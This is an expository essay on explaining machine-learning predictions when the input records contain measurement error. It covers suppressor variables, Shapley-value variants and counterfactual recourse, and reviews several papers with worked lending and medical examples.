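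They tested cc-Shapley in several settings. In a simulated population, a high body-mass index raised the risk of diabetes, and both the index and diabetes raised two blood-sugar measurements. Ordinary Shapley values made a high index look protective, while cc-Shapley values correctly showed it raising the risk. In another test, they predicted the level of one protein from seven others, using a published dataset and its known causal graph. The ordinary values for the protein PKC were mixed or negative, while the cc-Shapley values kept the slight positive association that PKC has with the predicted protein when considered alone.

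The protein result is weaker evidence, because nobody knows the correct importance values. Martin and Haufe also computed both kinds of value on cases simulated from a causal model they had fitted to the data. The method needs a causal graph, and each combination of feature and context needs two more fitted models, so they don't claim it scales to many features.

### Bugs that customers report

The glucose predictor has a second record it can use to correct the first, but Dillon and colleagues' model in the subscription example from SHAP's documentation does not. Their simulation calculates how many bugs a customer reports by multiplying the number encountered by a share that rises with the customer's need for the product. The model receives the number of bugs reported, but not the number encountered or the customer's need. Encountering more bugs and needing the product more both increase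 the number of reports, but they have opposite effects on renewal.

In an additive version with invented numbers, let need and encountered bugs be independent, each with variance 1, and let reported bugs be their sum. Let the renewal score be need minus 0.2 times the encountered bugs. A least-squares fit of the score on reported bugs alone has a slope of (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4.

| One more unit of | Effect on prediction | Effect on renewal score |
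|---|---|---|
| Reported bugs, changed only in the file | +0.4 | 0 |
| Bugs encountered | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Need for the product | +0.4 | +1 |

If a company fixes a bug, its predictions of renewal will fall and its actual renewals will rise. The true feature's effect on the prediction therefore has the opposite sign from its effect on renewal, even though the analyst intervened correctly on the right variable.

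A crash log that counts encountered bugs exactly would solve the problem. The best predictor would then be reported bugs minus 1.2 times logged bugs, and an encountered bug would change the prediction by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, the same as its effect on the renewal score. If the log has a reliability of 0.5, the weights on reported and logged bugs become 0.6 and −0.4. An encountered bug then raises the prediction by 0.2, although it still lowers the renewal score by 0.2.

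### What explanation methods do with suppressors

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2023), Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested how often common explanation methods highlight suppressors. They generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels in two classes. The class signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and a disturbance unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. A good linear classifier uses the upper right corner to cancel the disturbance in the upper left. The researchers counted a pixel as important only if its value was associated with the class, and scored each method on how well it ranked those pixels above the others (0.5 for chance, 1 for a perfect ranking).

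Permutation importance and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each case, levelled off at about 0.6, even when the classifier was almost perfectly accurate. Activation patterns and related methods approached 1. Some methods, including permutation importance, gave more importance to the upper right corner, which contained only the disturbance, than to the lower left, which contained only the signal.

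The test shows that popular methods don't isolate the features associated with the target, but it can't show that they misdescribe the classifier. Its scoring rule rewards association, which activation patterns measure directly, and penalises methods for reporting pixels that the classifier does use.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) replaces the images with two features and derives formulas for each method. Marginal and conditional Shapley values, permutation importance, LIME and integrated gradients all give the suppressor a non-zero value. The suppressor's coefficient can be more than twice that of the informative feature. In the weighbridge example, this would happen if the second record contained a third of the empty weight, because the predictor would have to multiply that record by three. Activation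 patterns and some other methods that use the correlations in the data give the suppressor exactly zero.

They also examined counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change in the inputs that would alter a decision. This change always involves the suppressor if the predictor uses it. Suppose the weighbridge records M₁ and M₂ are 2 and 0 relative to their averages, so the prediction is 2. The smallest edit that brings the prediction to 0 lowers M₁ by 1 and raises M₂ by 1. Trying to raise M₂ in the real world is useless, because making the lorry one unit heavier raises both records and leaves the prediction unchanged.

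The original activation patterns apply only to linear models, but Gjølbye and colleagues' method, PatternLocal, extends them to non-linear ones. It first approximates the predictor near one case with a linear function, using a method such as LIME. It then computes a local activation pattern by measuring how each input varies with that function's output across training cases from the same neighbourhood.

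They illustrate this with two signals, X₁ and X₂, and a disturbance, D, which give the records M₁ = X₁ + D, M₂ = X₂ − D and M₃ = D. The class depends on whether the two signals have the same sign. The best predictor uses (M₁ − M₃)(M₂ + M₃), whose slope in M₃ is usually not zero, so LIME and similar methods highlight the disturbance. In their simulation, PatternLocal gives the disturbance a value of almost zero.

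Their proof that the value is exactly zero uses covariances from the whole dataset, so it holds only for a wide neighbourhood. In the simpler weighbridge example, if load and empty weight each have variance 1 and the training cases are weighted by a normal curve with standard deviation 1, centred on the case being explained, the local pattern is proportional to (2, −1). The suppressor therefore still gets half as much importance as the informative record. With a much narrower curve, the pattern approaches the original weights, (1, −1). An analyst has to choose a neighbourhood small enough for the linear approximation to be accurate and large enough for the correction to work.

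On a benchmark of 64 × 64 images with geometric shapes, PatternLocal generally beat the other explanation methods on the non-linear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate against correlated noise, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better without using the classifier. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned each method's settings to match the known locations of the shapes in validation images. Users with real data have no known locations to tune against, which makes choosing the neighbourhood harder.

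Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether explanations of image classifiers depend much on what the classifiers have learned. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and trained neural networks on three versions:

- **Confounded:** a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures.
- **Balanced:** the watermark appeared on half of the pictures of each animal. It carried no information about the class, but a network could use it as a suppressor to recover the image underneath.
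- **No watermark:** the training pictures were unaltered.

The confounded networks had clearly learned to use the watermark. Their accuracy score (on the same scale from 0.5 to 1) was 0.92 on confounded test pictures and 0.79 on balanced ones. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on every version of the test pictures.

Clark and colleagues then ran five explanation methods on the same test pictures with and without the watermark, and measured how much importance each method assigned to the watermarked area relative to the whole picture. Adding the watermark roughly doubled this ratio, whichever pictures the network had trained on. Across the five methods, the presence of the watermark accounted for 45–67% of the variation in the ratio, while the network's group, confounded or balanced, accounted for only 2–3%.

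A high value for an uninformative watermark need not be a mistake, because a balanced network may need to detect the watermark to subtract it. The small difference between the confounded and balanced networks is a bigger problem, because someone looking for networks that use the watermark as a shortcut would learn almost nothing from these explanations.

The training version accounted for more of the variation, 8–31%, when Clark and colleagues included the networks that had never seen a watermark. These networks placed the most importance on the watermark, which may partly reflect a real response to an unfamiliar pattern, since watermarks slightly lowered their accuracy. But an explanation of a network's response should not depend heavily on how the file encodes brightness. When the researchers repeated the experiment with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones, accuracy barely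 changed, yet two of the methods now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods mainly follow visually prominent structure in the picture. They tested five methods on image classifiers, so their results do not extend directly to Shapley values for tabular records.

### Whether a suppressor is important

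Wilming and colleagues argue that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. They describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model that knows the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose more accurately. If an explanation lists sex as important, a clinician may conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

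Researchers who want to explain the predictor itself, such as Janzing and colleagues, require only that the predictor use the input. On their view, an explanation that gives sex a value of zero leaves out an input that can determine a diagnosis. If a clerk enters the wrong sex, the model subtracts the wrong baseline, and a healthy patient may appear ill.

The breakfast example separates the quantities the two sides have in mind. The effects in the table are per unit, and the first two are on the log-odds scale.

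| Quantity | Exact record | Reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of changing the record on the prediction | −0.16 | −0.053 |
| Effect of changing the real breakfast on the prediction | 0 | +0.053 |
| Effect of changing the real breakfast on diabetes | 0 | 0 |
| Association between recorded breakfast and diabetes | 0 | 0 |

The measurement intervention captures what the second group means by "use". With exact records, the feature intervention seems to support the first group, because its effect and the association are both zero. This agreement is accidental, because with reporting error, whether someone actually ate breakfast affects the prediction but still has no association with diabetes. Separating the two interventions therefore explains how breakfast can have a negative effect, a positive effect or none, but neither intervention measures association with the target.

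The association test can also exclude useful variables. In the earlier example where Y is 1 if two fair coins differ, it excludes both coins, although a predictor needs both. It also excludes both signal records, M₁ and M₂, in the illustration by Gjølbye and colleagues, who treat both as important and only the disturbance as a false positive, because neither record is associated with the class by itself.

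Martin and Haufe agree that looking at one feature at a time is not enough, but their example does not show this. They take Y to be the product of two fair 0/1 coins and say that neither coin is informative alone. But learning that one coin is 1 raises the expected value of Y from ¼ to ½. The example where Y is 1 if the coins differ and 0 otherwise does make their point, and cc-Shapley handles it well, giving each coin ¼ when they differ.

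To include the coins, the test has to allow association in the context of other features. But breakfast is also associated with diabetes once glucose is known, so a rule that allows any context would also include suppressors like breakfast. cc-Shapley excludes them by allowing only contexts set by intervention. That is reasonable for studying diabetes, where an artefact of observing glucose should get no credit. It is harder to justify for explaining a diagnosis, because the clinic did observe the patient's glucose, and the breakfast record changed what that reading meant.

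The rest of the dispute is about what readers infer from the word "important". Wilming and colleagues believe that people assume a highlighted feature is associated with the target. This is plausible, but their benchmark doesn't test it on readers. If they are right, calling the value "the effect of changing this entry on the prediction" would avoid the misunderstanding without hiding the suppressor. Restricting explanations to associated features would not prevent every error of this kind. For example, reported bugs are clearly associated with renewal, but a manager who concluded that bugs encourage customers to renew would be wrong.

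## How much of one prediction is measurement error

When an applicant's high recorded income raises her prediction, part of the increase may be due to her real income and part to an error in the record. Explanations that change the recorded values don't need to separate the two. In Janzing and colleagues' approach, the marginal shares of the recorded values add up exactly to the difference between her prediction and the average prediction, however wrong the records are. Shares for the true features generally don't add up to that difference.

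Shapley values add up to the worth of the prediction with everything fixed, a property that *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists under the name of efficiency. If an analyst fixes all the true features, the errors can still vary, so the expected prediction is E[f(M) | X = x]. The gap for one person therefore has two parts:

f(m) − E[f(M)] = (E[f(M) | X = x] − E[f(M)]) + (f(m) − E[f(M) | X = x])

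The first part is split among the true features. The second part, the error remainder, averages zero across people with the same true features, so it disappears from any report of average effects, but it can make up most of a single prediction.

For a linear predictor and errors that average zero, each record's contribution splits in the same way:

wⱼ(mⱼ − μⱼ) = wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ) + wⱼeⱼ

Here μⱼ is the average of feature j and eⱼ is this person's error in recording it.

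### One applicant's file

When the income record has an error variance of 1 and savings are recorded exactly, least squares gives the lender's predictor weights of 0.265 on recorded income and 0.588 on recorded savings. An applicant has a recorded income of 2 and recorded savings of 0, where 0 is average. Her prediction is 0.265 × 2 ≈ 0.529, and the marginal method attributes all of it to recorded income.

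Nobody knows her real income, but the lender can estimate it. In this example the repayment score equals real income, so the prediction, 0.529, is also the best estimate of her real income. The remaining 1.471 of her recorded income is the expected error. Of the 0.529 credited to recorded income, 0.265 × 0.529 = 0.140 therefore reflects real income and 0.265 × 1.471 = 0.389 reflects error.

The savings record is a reason to attribute more of the recorded income to error. Among all applicants, real income and the error each have variance 1, so someone who saw only the recorded income of 2 would attribute half of it to error. Among applicants with average savings, real income averages 0 and has a variance of only 0.36, while the error still has a variance of 1. For these applicants, real income accounts on average for 0.36/1.36, or 26%, of a recorded income of 2, and error accounts for the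 other 74%.

If her savings were 1.6, the level expected for someone with a real income of 2, the estimate of her real income would rise to 1.471. The credit for recorded income would still be 0.529, but 0.389 of it would now reflect real income and 0.140 would reflect measurement error. The marginal share of recorded income is the same in both files, even though one file supports the recorded income and the other makes it doubtful.

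These are averages over applicants with the same file. If all the variables are normally distributed, the standard deviation of her real income given both records is 0.51, and the part that reflects income lies between −0.13 and 0.41 in 95% of such cases. Some applicants really earn 2 and save little, so it would be wrong to tell one of them that the lender had found a mistake.

Causal Shapley values for the true features show the missing amount. Suppose income causes savings. If the analyst fixes income first, it contributes 0.735 × 0.529 = 0.389, and savings then contribute −0.249. If she fixes savings first, they contribute 0 and income contributes 0.140. The averages are 0.265 for income and −0.125 for savings, which add up to 0.140. The remaining 0.389 of the prediction is due to measurement error.

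Sharma, Li and Jiao (2022), in *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value*, found a similar remainder when they explained daily changes in an advertising system at Microsoft. They divided a change in the number of ads matched per search query between query volume and advertiser demand. The shares may not add up to the observed change, because random variation also differs between the two days being compared. They recommend choosing a reference day with similar conditions, and when they used the same weekday one week earlier, the discrepancy stayed below 0.10% on every day they examined. This probably worked so well because the metric averages over some 250 query categories, whereas a single loan file involves no such averaging.

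### Errors as contributors

One way to close the gap is to give errors their own share. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2024) developed a method that can do this in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, although they did not design it for measurement error. They write each variable as a function of its causes and its own noise term, substitute these equations into one another until the target depends only on noise terms, and divide the target's variance among those terms. To give the result a causal meaning, they imagine redrawing a variable while preserving its usual dependence on its causes. For an income record, that would mean having a clerk record the same income again.

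In the linear case the method reduces to a simple analysis of variance. If income causes savings, the lender's prediction is

f(M) = 0.735 N₁ + 0.588 N₂ + 0.265 E

where N₁ is income's own noise, with variance 1, and N₂ is the variation in savings that income does not explain, with variance 0.36. Squaring each coefficient and multiplying by the variance gives the first row below. The second row shows what happens if the analyst leaves the true features out of the graph and treats recorded income as the cause of recorded savings.

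| Graph | Income | Savings | Error in the income record |
|---|---|---|---|
| True features and records separate | 73.5% | 16.9% | 9.5% |
| Records treated as the features | 68% | 32% | no separate share |

In the second row, the error becomes part of income's own noise. A noisy income record predicts savings less well than real income does, so more of the variation in savings appears to originate in savings itself. The share attributed to savings almost doubles, although neither the predictor nor the applicants have changed.

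Once the records are in the graph, a record gets credit only for what it adds to the feature it measures. PyWhy's *Estimating intrinsic causal influences in real-world examples*, part of the documentation for an open-source causal library, explains that a variable has zero influence if it only passes on what it inherits. The savings record is exact, so it gets no credit despite its weight of 0.588, and the income record gets only the 9.5% that comes from its error. These figures would mislead an engineer who wants to know which entries the predictor uses. They are more useful to someone deciding whether to pay for better records, because they show how much of the variation in predictions comes from the recording process. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) extends such contributions to neural networks and relates them to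 Sobol' indices, a standard way of dividing a function's variance among its inputs.

The same noise terms can explain a single case. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) describes an earlier method that traces an unusual value back to the noise term of every variable in the graph, on the reasoning that a variable with unusual noise is a likely root cause. For the applicant with records of 2 and 0, the expected contributions are 0.389 from income, −0.249 from savings and 0.389 from the recording error, which add up to her prediction of 0.529. The error contributed as much as her income did, which the prediction alone doesn't show.

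For a non-linear predictor, the analyst also has to decide when the error enters the calculation. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a recorded income above 0, and real income and error are independent normal variables with variance 1. An applicant has a real income of −0.5 and an error of 0.8, so her recorded income is 0.3 and she gets the loan. The prediction is 1, which is 0.5 above the average prediction.

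| Treatment of the error | Share of real income | Share of error |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder after fixing real income | −0.19 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary Shapley contributor | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The remainder is always calculated with the error last. Someone with her real income has a 31% chance of approval, which is 0.19 below average, and the error accounts for everything above that 31%. The Shapley calculation also uses the opposite order. With the error fixed at 0.8, an applicant with a random income is approved 79% of the time, so learning that her income is high enough adds 0.21. Income's contributions in the two orders almost cancel, so it gets almost no share.

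The remainder seems the better choice for explaining a decision to an applicant, because both of its parts are easy to understand. One is how people in her position usually fare, and the other is how far her own records departed from that. An explanation of how the predictor uses the file needs no line for error. In either case, somebody has to estimate the error. *Estimating intrinsic causal influences in real-world examples* warns that an analyst can obtain noise terms only by modelling each causal relationship explicitly. For a record, this includes the relationship between the entry and a true value that nobody has seen.

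*Counterfactual Formulation of Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease* (2023) also defines root causes through noise terms. It notes that nature can intervene on all of these terms, but people can intervene only on some that they observe. A typing error in a loan file is a noise term that people can change by correcting the record.

### A fresh error or the same one

A feature intervention averages over the usual errors, as if the lender measured the applicant again with a new error. The applicant may instead want the answer to a counterfactual question about herself, which is what the decision would have been if her income had been higher and everything else, including the error, had stayed the same. According to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), we answer an interventional question using the distribution of the noise in the population, and a counterfactual question using what we can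 infer about the noise from the observed case.

Analysts compute a counterfactual in three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the noise terms from what happened to this person.
2. Action: set the chosen feature to its new value.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on it, with the same noise terms.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) applies these steps to people who face an automated decision. In its example, the analyst observes all the features, so the first step, abduction, determines every noise term exactly: it is the feature's observed value minus the value predicted from its causes. With noisy records, the analyst doesn't observe the true values, so abduction usually yields only a distribution of possible errors.

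For a rise in income by a fixed amount, though, we don't need to know the measurement error. If real income rises by δ and the error stays the same, recorded income also rises by δ. If the predictor uses nothing else that depends on income, the counterfactual prediction is the same as the one we get by raising recorded income by δ directly.

The answer changes if the error is drawn again. Suppose the lender with the threshold at 0 has rejected an applicant whose recorded income is −1. Given that record, her real income has a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 0.5. If her real income rises by δ and is measured again with a new error of variance 1, the lender approves her with probability Φ((δ − 0.5)/√1.5).

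| Rise in real income | Same error | Fresh error: chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rejected | 34% |
| 0.9 | Rejected | 63% |
| 1.2 | Approved | 72% |
| 2 | Approved | 89% |

If the lender measures her income again, with a new error, she has a 34% chance of approval even if her income has not changed, because the first record was probably too low. An income rise of 1.2 guarantees approval if the error stays the same, but fails in 28% of cases if the error is new.

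With a linear predictor, the rise in real income has the same effect whether the measurement error stays the same or is drawn afresh. For the earlier applicant with records of 2 and 0, one more unit of real income, together with the savings it causes, adds 0.735. If the error stays the same, her prediction goes from 0.529 to 1.265. With a fresh error, it would average 0.140 without the rise and 0.875 with it. The comparison has to treat the error the same way on both sides. An analyst who subtracted her old prediction from the average new one would get 0.346 and underestimate the effect of income, because the change would also include the loss of an error that had raised her old prediction.

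The distinction also affects how analysts divide an outcome among its causes. *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) introduced do-Shapley values. Martin and Haufe point out that these explain the real outcome Y, whereas causal Shapley values explain the prediction. Sharma and colleagues object that do-Shapley values average over the noise and so cannot explain a single event. Their method, CF-Shapley, keeps the noise of the observed day. In simulations where they knew which of two categories had mattered more, it picked the right one nearly every time when advertisers' demand had changed, and 70–80% of the time when query volume had changed. No other method, including do-Shapley, did better than 50%. But CF-Shapley also used separate models for each category, while do-Shapley used a less accurate model of the overall metric,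 so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from keeping the noise.

Real errors often fall between the two extremes. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, criticise earlier work on recourse for assuming that nothing about a person changes between two decisions except what follows from the recommended action. They divide each noise term into a part that stays fixed and a part that circumstances may redraw. In their example, a student fails an exam and retakes it after attending office hours. Her ability stays the same, but her sleep and stress differ on the second day. The score is

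T = (1 for attending office hours) + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

where the last three variables are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a pass requires a score of at least 1. Consider a student who skipped office hours and scored 0.5. If everything else stayed the same, attending would bring her score to 1.5 and she would certainly pass. If only her ability stayed the same, her chance would be 57%. If all three were redrawn, it would be 50%.

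In a loan file, some errors have a lasting source, such as an employer who reports a yearly bonus as regular pay. These errors correspond to ability, while a typing slip is more like a bad night's sleep. If the lender remeasured the applicant with records of 2 and 0, and her circumstances had not changed, the prediction for her would average 0.140 + 0.389r, where r is the share of the error variance that comes from lasting sources.

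Average and individual answers can differ even without measurement error. In another of Plečko and colleagues' examples, four features are each 0 or 1, and approval requires at least three ones. The third feature can be 1 only if the first is 1, and then it is 1 half the time. A person with four zeros changes the first and fourth features to 1. An interventional calculation that conditions on the second and third features still being 0 after the change gives an approval probability of 0. The counterfactual probability is ½, because the third feature had to be 0 while the first was 0, so its old value is no evidence of what it will be once the first is 1.

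Keeping a person's error the same when her feature changes is an assumption that ordinary experiments may be unable to test. Plečko and colleagues describe two causal models that make the same predictions for every observation and every intervention but different predictions for individuals. If we apply their example to measurement, the first model always adds the error to a feature that is 0 or 1, while the second adds it when the feature is 0 and subtracts it when the feature is 1. Since the error is normally distributed around zero, both models produce the same distribution of records across the population. Suppose someone's feature is 0, her record is 0.5, and approval requires a record of at least 1. If her feature changes to 1, the first model gives a record of 1.5 and she is approved, while the second gives 0.5 and she is rejected again.

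## What must be known to compute each answer

Anyone who can run the predictor and has a few hundred past files can compute the average effect of changing a record. The average effect of changing a true feature also depends on causal links and measurement errors, which the files don't show.

### The two procedures

| | Measurement intervention | Feature intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | The chosen entries in the file | The chosen true features |
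| Fill in the rest | Copy the other entries from a past file | Draw the other true features in causal order, each from its distribution given its causes |
| Make the records | Nothing to do | Add a random error to each true value |
| Query the predictor | Run f on the file | Run f on the simulated records |
| Average | Over many past files | Over many draws |
| Needed | The predictor and a sample of records | The predictor, a causal graph, the response of each feature to its causes, and the distribution of the errors |

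To draw features in causal order, the analyst starts with those that have no causes in the graph and works downwards.

The lender's predictor gives recorded income a weight of 0.265 and recorded savings a weight of 0.588. Income causes savings, and the income record has an error variance of 1. Here, this simulation reproduces the 0.735 effect of a one-unit increase in real income.

This simulation must use the responses of the true features. If the analyst estimates the link by regressing recorded savings on recorded income, attenuation halves the slope from 0.8 to 0.4. The simulation then gives income an effect of 0.265 + 0.4 × 0.588 = 0.500, which is less than the 0.588 for savings, so she ranks the two features incorrectly even though her graph and predictor are right.

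### Partial knowledge of the causal order

Few analysts can draw a complete causal graph. For causal Shapley values, Heskes and colleagues ask only that the analyst sort the features into groups and put the groups in causal order, which produces a chain graph. For each group, she also has to decide why its members are correlated:

- If a hidden common cause explains the correlation, fixing one member does not affect the others. The program draws the others given the earlier groups alone.
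- If the members influence one another, the program also conditions on the values of the fixed members.

For the bike rentals, Heskes and colleagues put the long-term trend first, then two variables for the season, then all the weather variables. They treated the seasonal variables as having a common cause. Because they did not know how the weather variables were related, they treated them as influencing one another. One weather variable, the "feeling temperature", normally combines temperature with wind and humidity. Treating the influence as mutual wrongly implies that setting the feeling temperature would change the actual temperature.

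The method replaces each do-intervention with ordinary conditional distributions. Heskes and colleagues estimated these from the training data by assuming that the features were jointly normal. When the records are noisy, these distributions have the same problem as the slope of 0.4. The chain graph has to describe the true features, with the records and their errors added below them.

### Why the records cannot settle the answer

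The same files can fit several causal directions, as the lender's example showed, and many levels of measurement error. In the lender's files, recorded income has a variance of 2, recorded savings have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If everything is normally distributed with mean zero, these three numbers are all the lender can learn from the inputs, however many files it collects.

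Suppose the analyst knows that income causes savings and that the savings record is exact, but does not know the error variance s of the income record. Real income then has variance 2 − s, and each unit of it raises savings by 0.8/(2 − s). The part of savings that income does not explain has variance 1 − 0.64/(2 − s). This cannot be negative, so s can be anything from 0 to 1.36. Over that range, the effect of a unit of real income on the prediction rises from 0.500 to 1.000.

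Past repayment scores narrow the range of the effect to between 0.500 and 0.735, because if s were above 1, income and savings would have to explain more than all of the variance in repayment. The effect could still be above or below the 0.588 for savings.

### When the error mechanism is known

One noisy record of a confounder can be enough to estimate a causal effect if the analyst knows how its errors arise. Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald (2026) prove this in *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* for a treatment, an outcome and a hidden confounder that affects both. In the lender's case, savings are the treatment, repayment is the outcome, real income is the confounder, and recorded income is its proxy. The result requires recorded income to be independent of savings and repayment, given real income.

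If a clerk enters the wrong one of two income categories 10% of the time, and 34% of applicants are recorded as having a high income, the true share p satisfies 0.34 = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), so p is 30%. Repeating this calculation for each combination of savings and repayment gives the joint distribution of savings, repayment and real income, which the analyst can use to adjust for income in the usual way. If the clerk is wrong half the time, the recorded share is 50% whatever the true share is, so the correction is impossible.

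For continuous values, Vollmer and colleagues require the record to be a one-to-one function of the true value plus independent noise. The record needs at least as many dimensions as the confounder, and the Fourier transform of the noise density must never be zero, which holds for normal, Laplace and gamma noise. A record of the squared value would not be one-to-one because it loses the sign.

In the linear case with normal variables, which Kuroki and Pearl had already solved, the analyst subtracts the error variance from the variance of the record. With V = Var(M₁) − Var(E), the effect of savings X₂ on repayment is

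[Cov(X₂, Y) − Cov(M₁, X₂) · Cov(M₁, Y) / V] / [Var(X₂) − Cov(M₁, X₂)² / V]

If the lender ignores the error, V is 2 and the formula gives 0.4/0.68 = 0.588, the misleading regression weight. If the lender uses the correct error variance of 1, V is 1 and the formula gives the true effect of 0.

Vollmer and colleagues also built a neural network, SPICE-Net, that applies the idea to curved relationships. In simulations, it was nearly as accurate as adjusting for the true confounder. They also tested it on a light tunnel, a computer-controlled optical device with known causal links. They measured the proxy's measurement error by setting the confounder to zero and recording how much the proxy still varied. Few lenders could run such an experiment on their applicants. A variant that estimates the noise level from the same data has no theoretical guarantee, and it did worse than SPICE-Net when the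 tunnel's records were noisier.

These results concern effects on the target. An analyst can't replace the target with the prediction f(M), because f uses recorded income directly. Even given real income, recorded income still carries information about the prediction, so the independence condition fails. She can instead recover the joint distribution of the true features, then use it in the simulation above, adding the known errors and running f. Vollmer and colleagues prove that the effect is still identifiable when savings and repayment are also noisy, provided that the analyst knows all three error mechanisms and each satisfies the same kind of condition.

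### When the error variance is unknown

Pöllänen and Marttinen (2023), in *Identifiable Causal Inference with Noisy Treatment and No Side Information*, consider a treatment measured with error of unknown variance, such as a single blood-pressure reading used in place of a patient's long-term blood pressure. They assume that the error averages zero and is independent of everything else, that the data include all confounders, measured without error, and that the outcome is a smooth function of the true treatment plus independent noise. For at least one combination of confounder values, that function must not be a straight line or be flat over any interval.

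Curvature helps because measurement error in the treatment scatters the outcomes more where the curve is steep than where it is flat, while noise in the outcome scatters them equally everywhere. On a straight line, both kinds of noise produce even scatter, and if the variables are also normal, no amount of data can separate them. The lender's example is linear and normal, so this method could not find its error variance.

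Pöllänen and Marttinen tested their method on 200 simulated datasets for each combination of three noise levels and three sample sizes. It did clearly better than ignoring the error, and supplying the true error variance improved it only modestly. They also tested it on survey data on the education and wages of 2,990 men, with simulated wages and simulated errors in years of education. The method again did better than ignoring the error, but by less, and supplying the error variance helped more. One likely reason is that the method treats years of education as continuous and normally distributed.

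Applying this result to a prediction also takes an extra step. In their graph the confounders are causes of the treatment, so they stay the same when the treatment changes. The analyst can add an error of the estimated size to the new treatment value, then run f on the sum and the old confounders. If f also uses effects of the treatment, as the lender's model does, she has to model those effects separately.

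### Reading the model's response as an effect in the world

A cheaper approach would be to change the record and hope that the predictor's response says something about the target. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, work out when this is justified. They switch a yes/no input from 0 to 1, hold the other inputs at their recorded values, and average the change in the prediction over many cases. Their first theorem states that the average is non-zero if and only if the input is a direct cause of the target, under four conditions:

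- The data include every relevant variable.
- None of the inputs is an effect of the target.
- The model gives the exact probability of the target for each combination of inputs.
- The statistical dependences in the data are exactly those that the causal graph implies, which is called faithfulness.

Even then, the average effect can be zero for a direct cause that raises the prediction in some cases and lowers it equally in others. Faithfulness rules out some but not all of these cancellations.

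Measurement error violates the first condition, because the true feature is then a missing variable. A second theorem allows for hidden direct causes if each has an observed cause or an observed direct effect among the inputs. Cheng and colleagues accept such inputs as substitutes for the hidden cause and prove that they also have a non-zero average effect. Recorded income and savings both qualify, since both are direct effects of real income. Even though the theorem holds, the lender still can't tell which of the two an applicant should change.

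Hidden causes also create false positives, which are inputs with a non-zero effect that are neither direct causes nor substitutes. Cheng and colleagues show that some of these are statistically independent of the target, so a simple test can remove them, but others remain. Cheng and colleagues consider a causal reading impossible if a hidden direct cause has no observed cause or effect among the inputs.

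Cheng and colleagues checked the theorems on simulated data with logistic regression and random forests. Without hidden variables, the inputs with non-zero effects matched the direct causes almost perfectly. Agreement was between 84% and 99% with hidden causes that had substitutes, and fell to about 70% with six hidden causes that had no substitutes. The formula they print for agreement can never give less than 100%, so these figures need some caution. They probably meant the share of true causes found, which would not penalise false positives.

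### Learning effects from simulated causal models

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, trained a neural network to estimate causal effects from a table of data without a graph. For each feature, FADO estimates how many standard deviations the target would change if someone moved the feature from one standard deviation below its average to one above. It doesn't use the lender's predictor, so it addresses the question about Y but not the two about f(M).

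Flaxman and colleagues generated training tables from 11 families of structural causal models, including linear, curved and mixed-type models and some with hidden confounders. Because they had each model's equations, they could compute the true effects and train a neural network to predict them. Given a new table, the network estimates the effects of all the features at once.

They prove that the ideal version of this network returns the average effect across the simulated causal models, weighted by how probable each model is given the table. If several models fit the table equally well, more data will not distinguish them, and the answer depends on how often each appeared in training. In the lender's example, a unit of savings raises repayment by 0.8 if savings cause income, but not at all if income causes savings or a common cause explains the correlation. If the simulator gave these three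 models equal weight, the network would estimate 0.27, which is wrong under all three.

On new models from the training families, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects for curved relationships, 0.83 with hidden confounders, and 0.79 for linear models with normal noise. The correlations for SHAP values ranged from 0.34 to 0.64 across all the settings, which is unsurprising because SHAP explains predictions rather than estimating causal effects. LiNGAM, an older algorithm that assumes linear links and non-normal noise, did better than FADO where those assumptions held.

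A harder test used real covariates and simulated outcomes, and added decoy columns that have no effect on the target. The table gives the average size of the effects estimated for the decoys, as a range across settings, so lower values are better.

| Decoy | FADO | Linear regression on all columns |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0.004–0.008 | 0.002–0.005 |
| Proxy correlated with a true cause | 0.18–0.53 | 0.01–0.02 |
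| Function of the outcome | 0.35–1.12 | 1.04–1.86 |
| Noisy copy of a hidden confounder | 0.34–0.81 | 0.06–0.37 |

Flaxman and colleagues write that FADO reliably gives proxies an effect of zero, but these figures don't support that. Regression did much better on proxies because it could condition on the true causes, which were in the table.

The noisy copy most closely matches a loan file, where recorded income is a noisy copy of real income. The benchmark counts any effect attributed to the copy as an error, since changing the copy doesn't change the outcome. But a lender who reads the column as "income" wants the effect of real income, and FADO cannot determine which effect is meant. None of its 11 families is designed specifically for measurement error.

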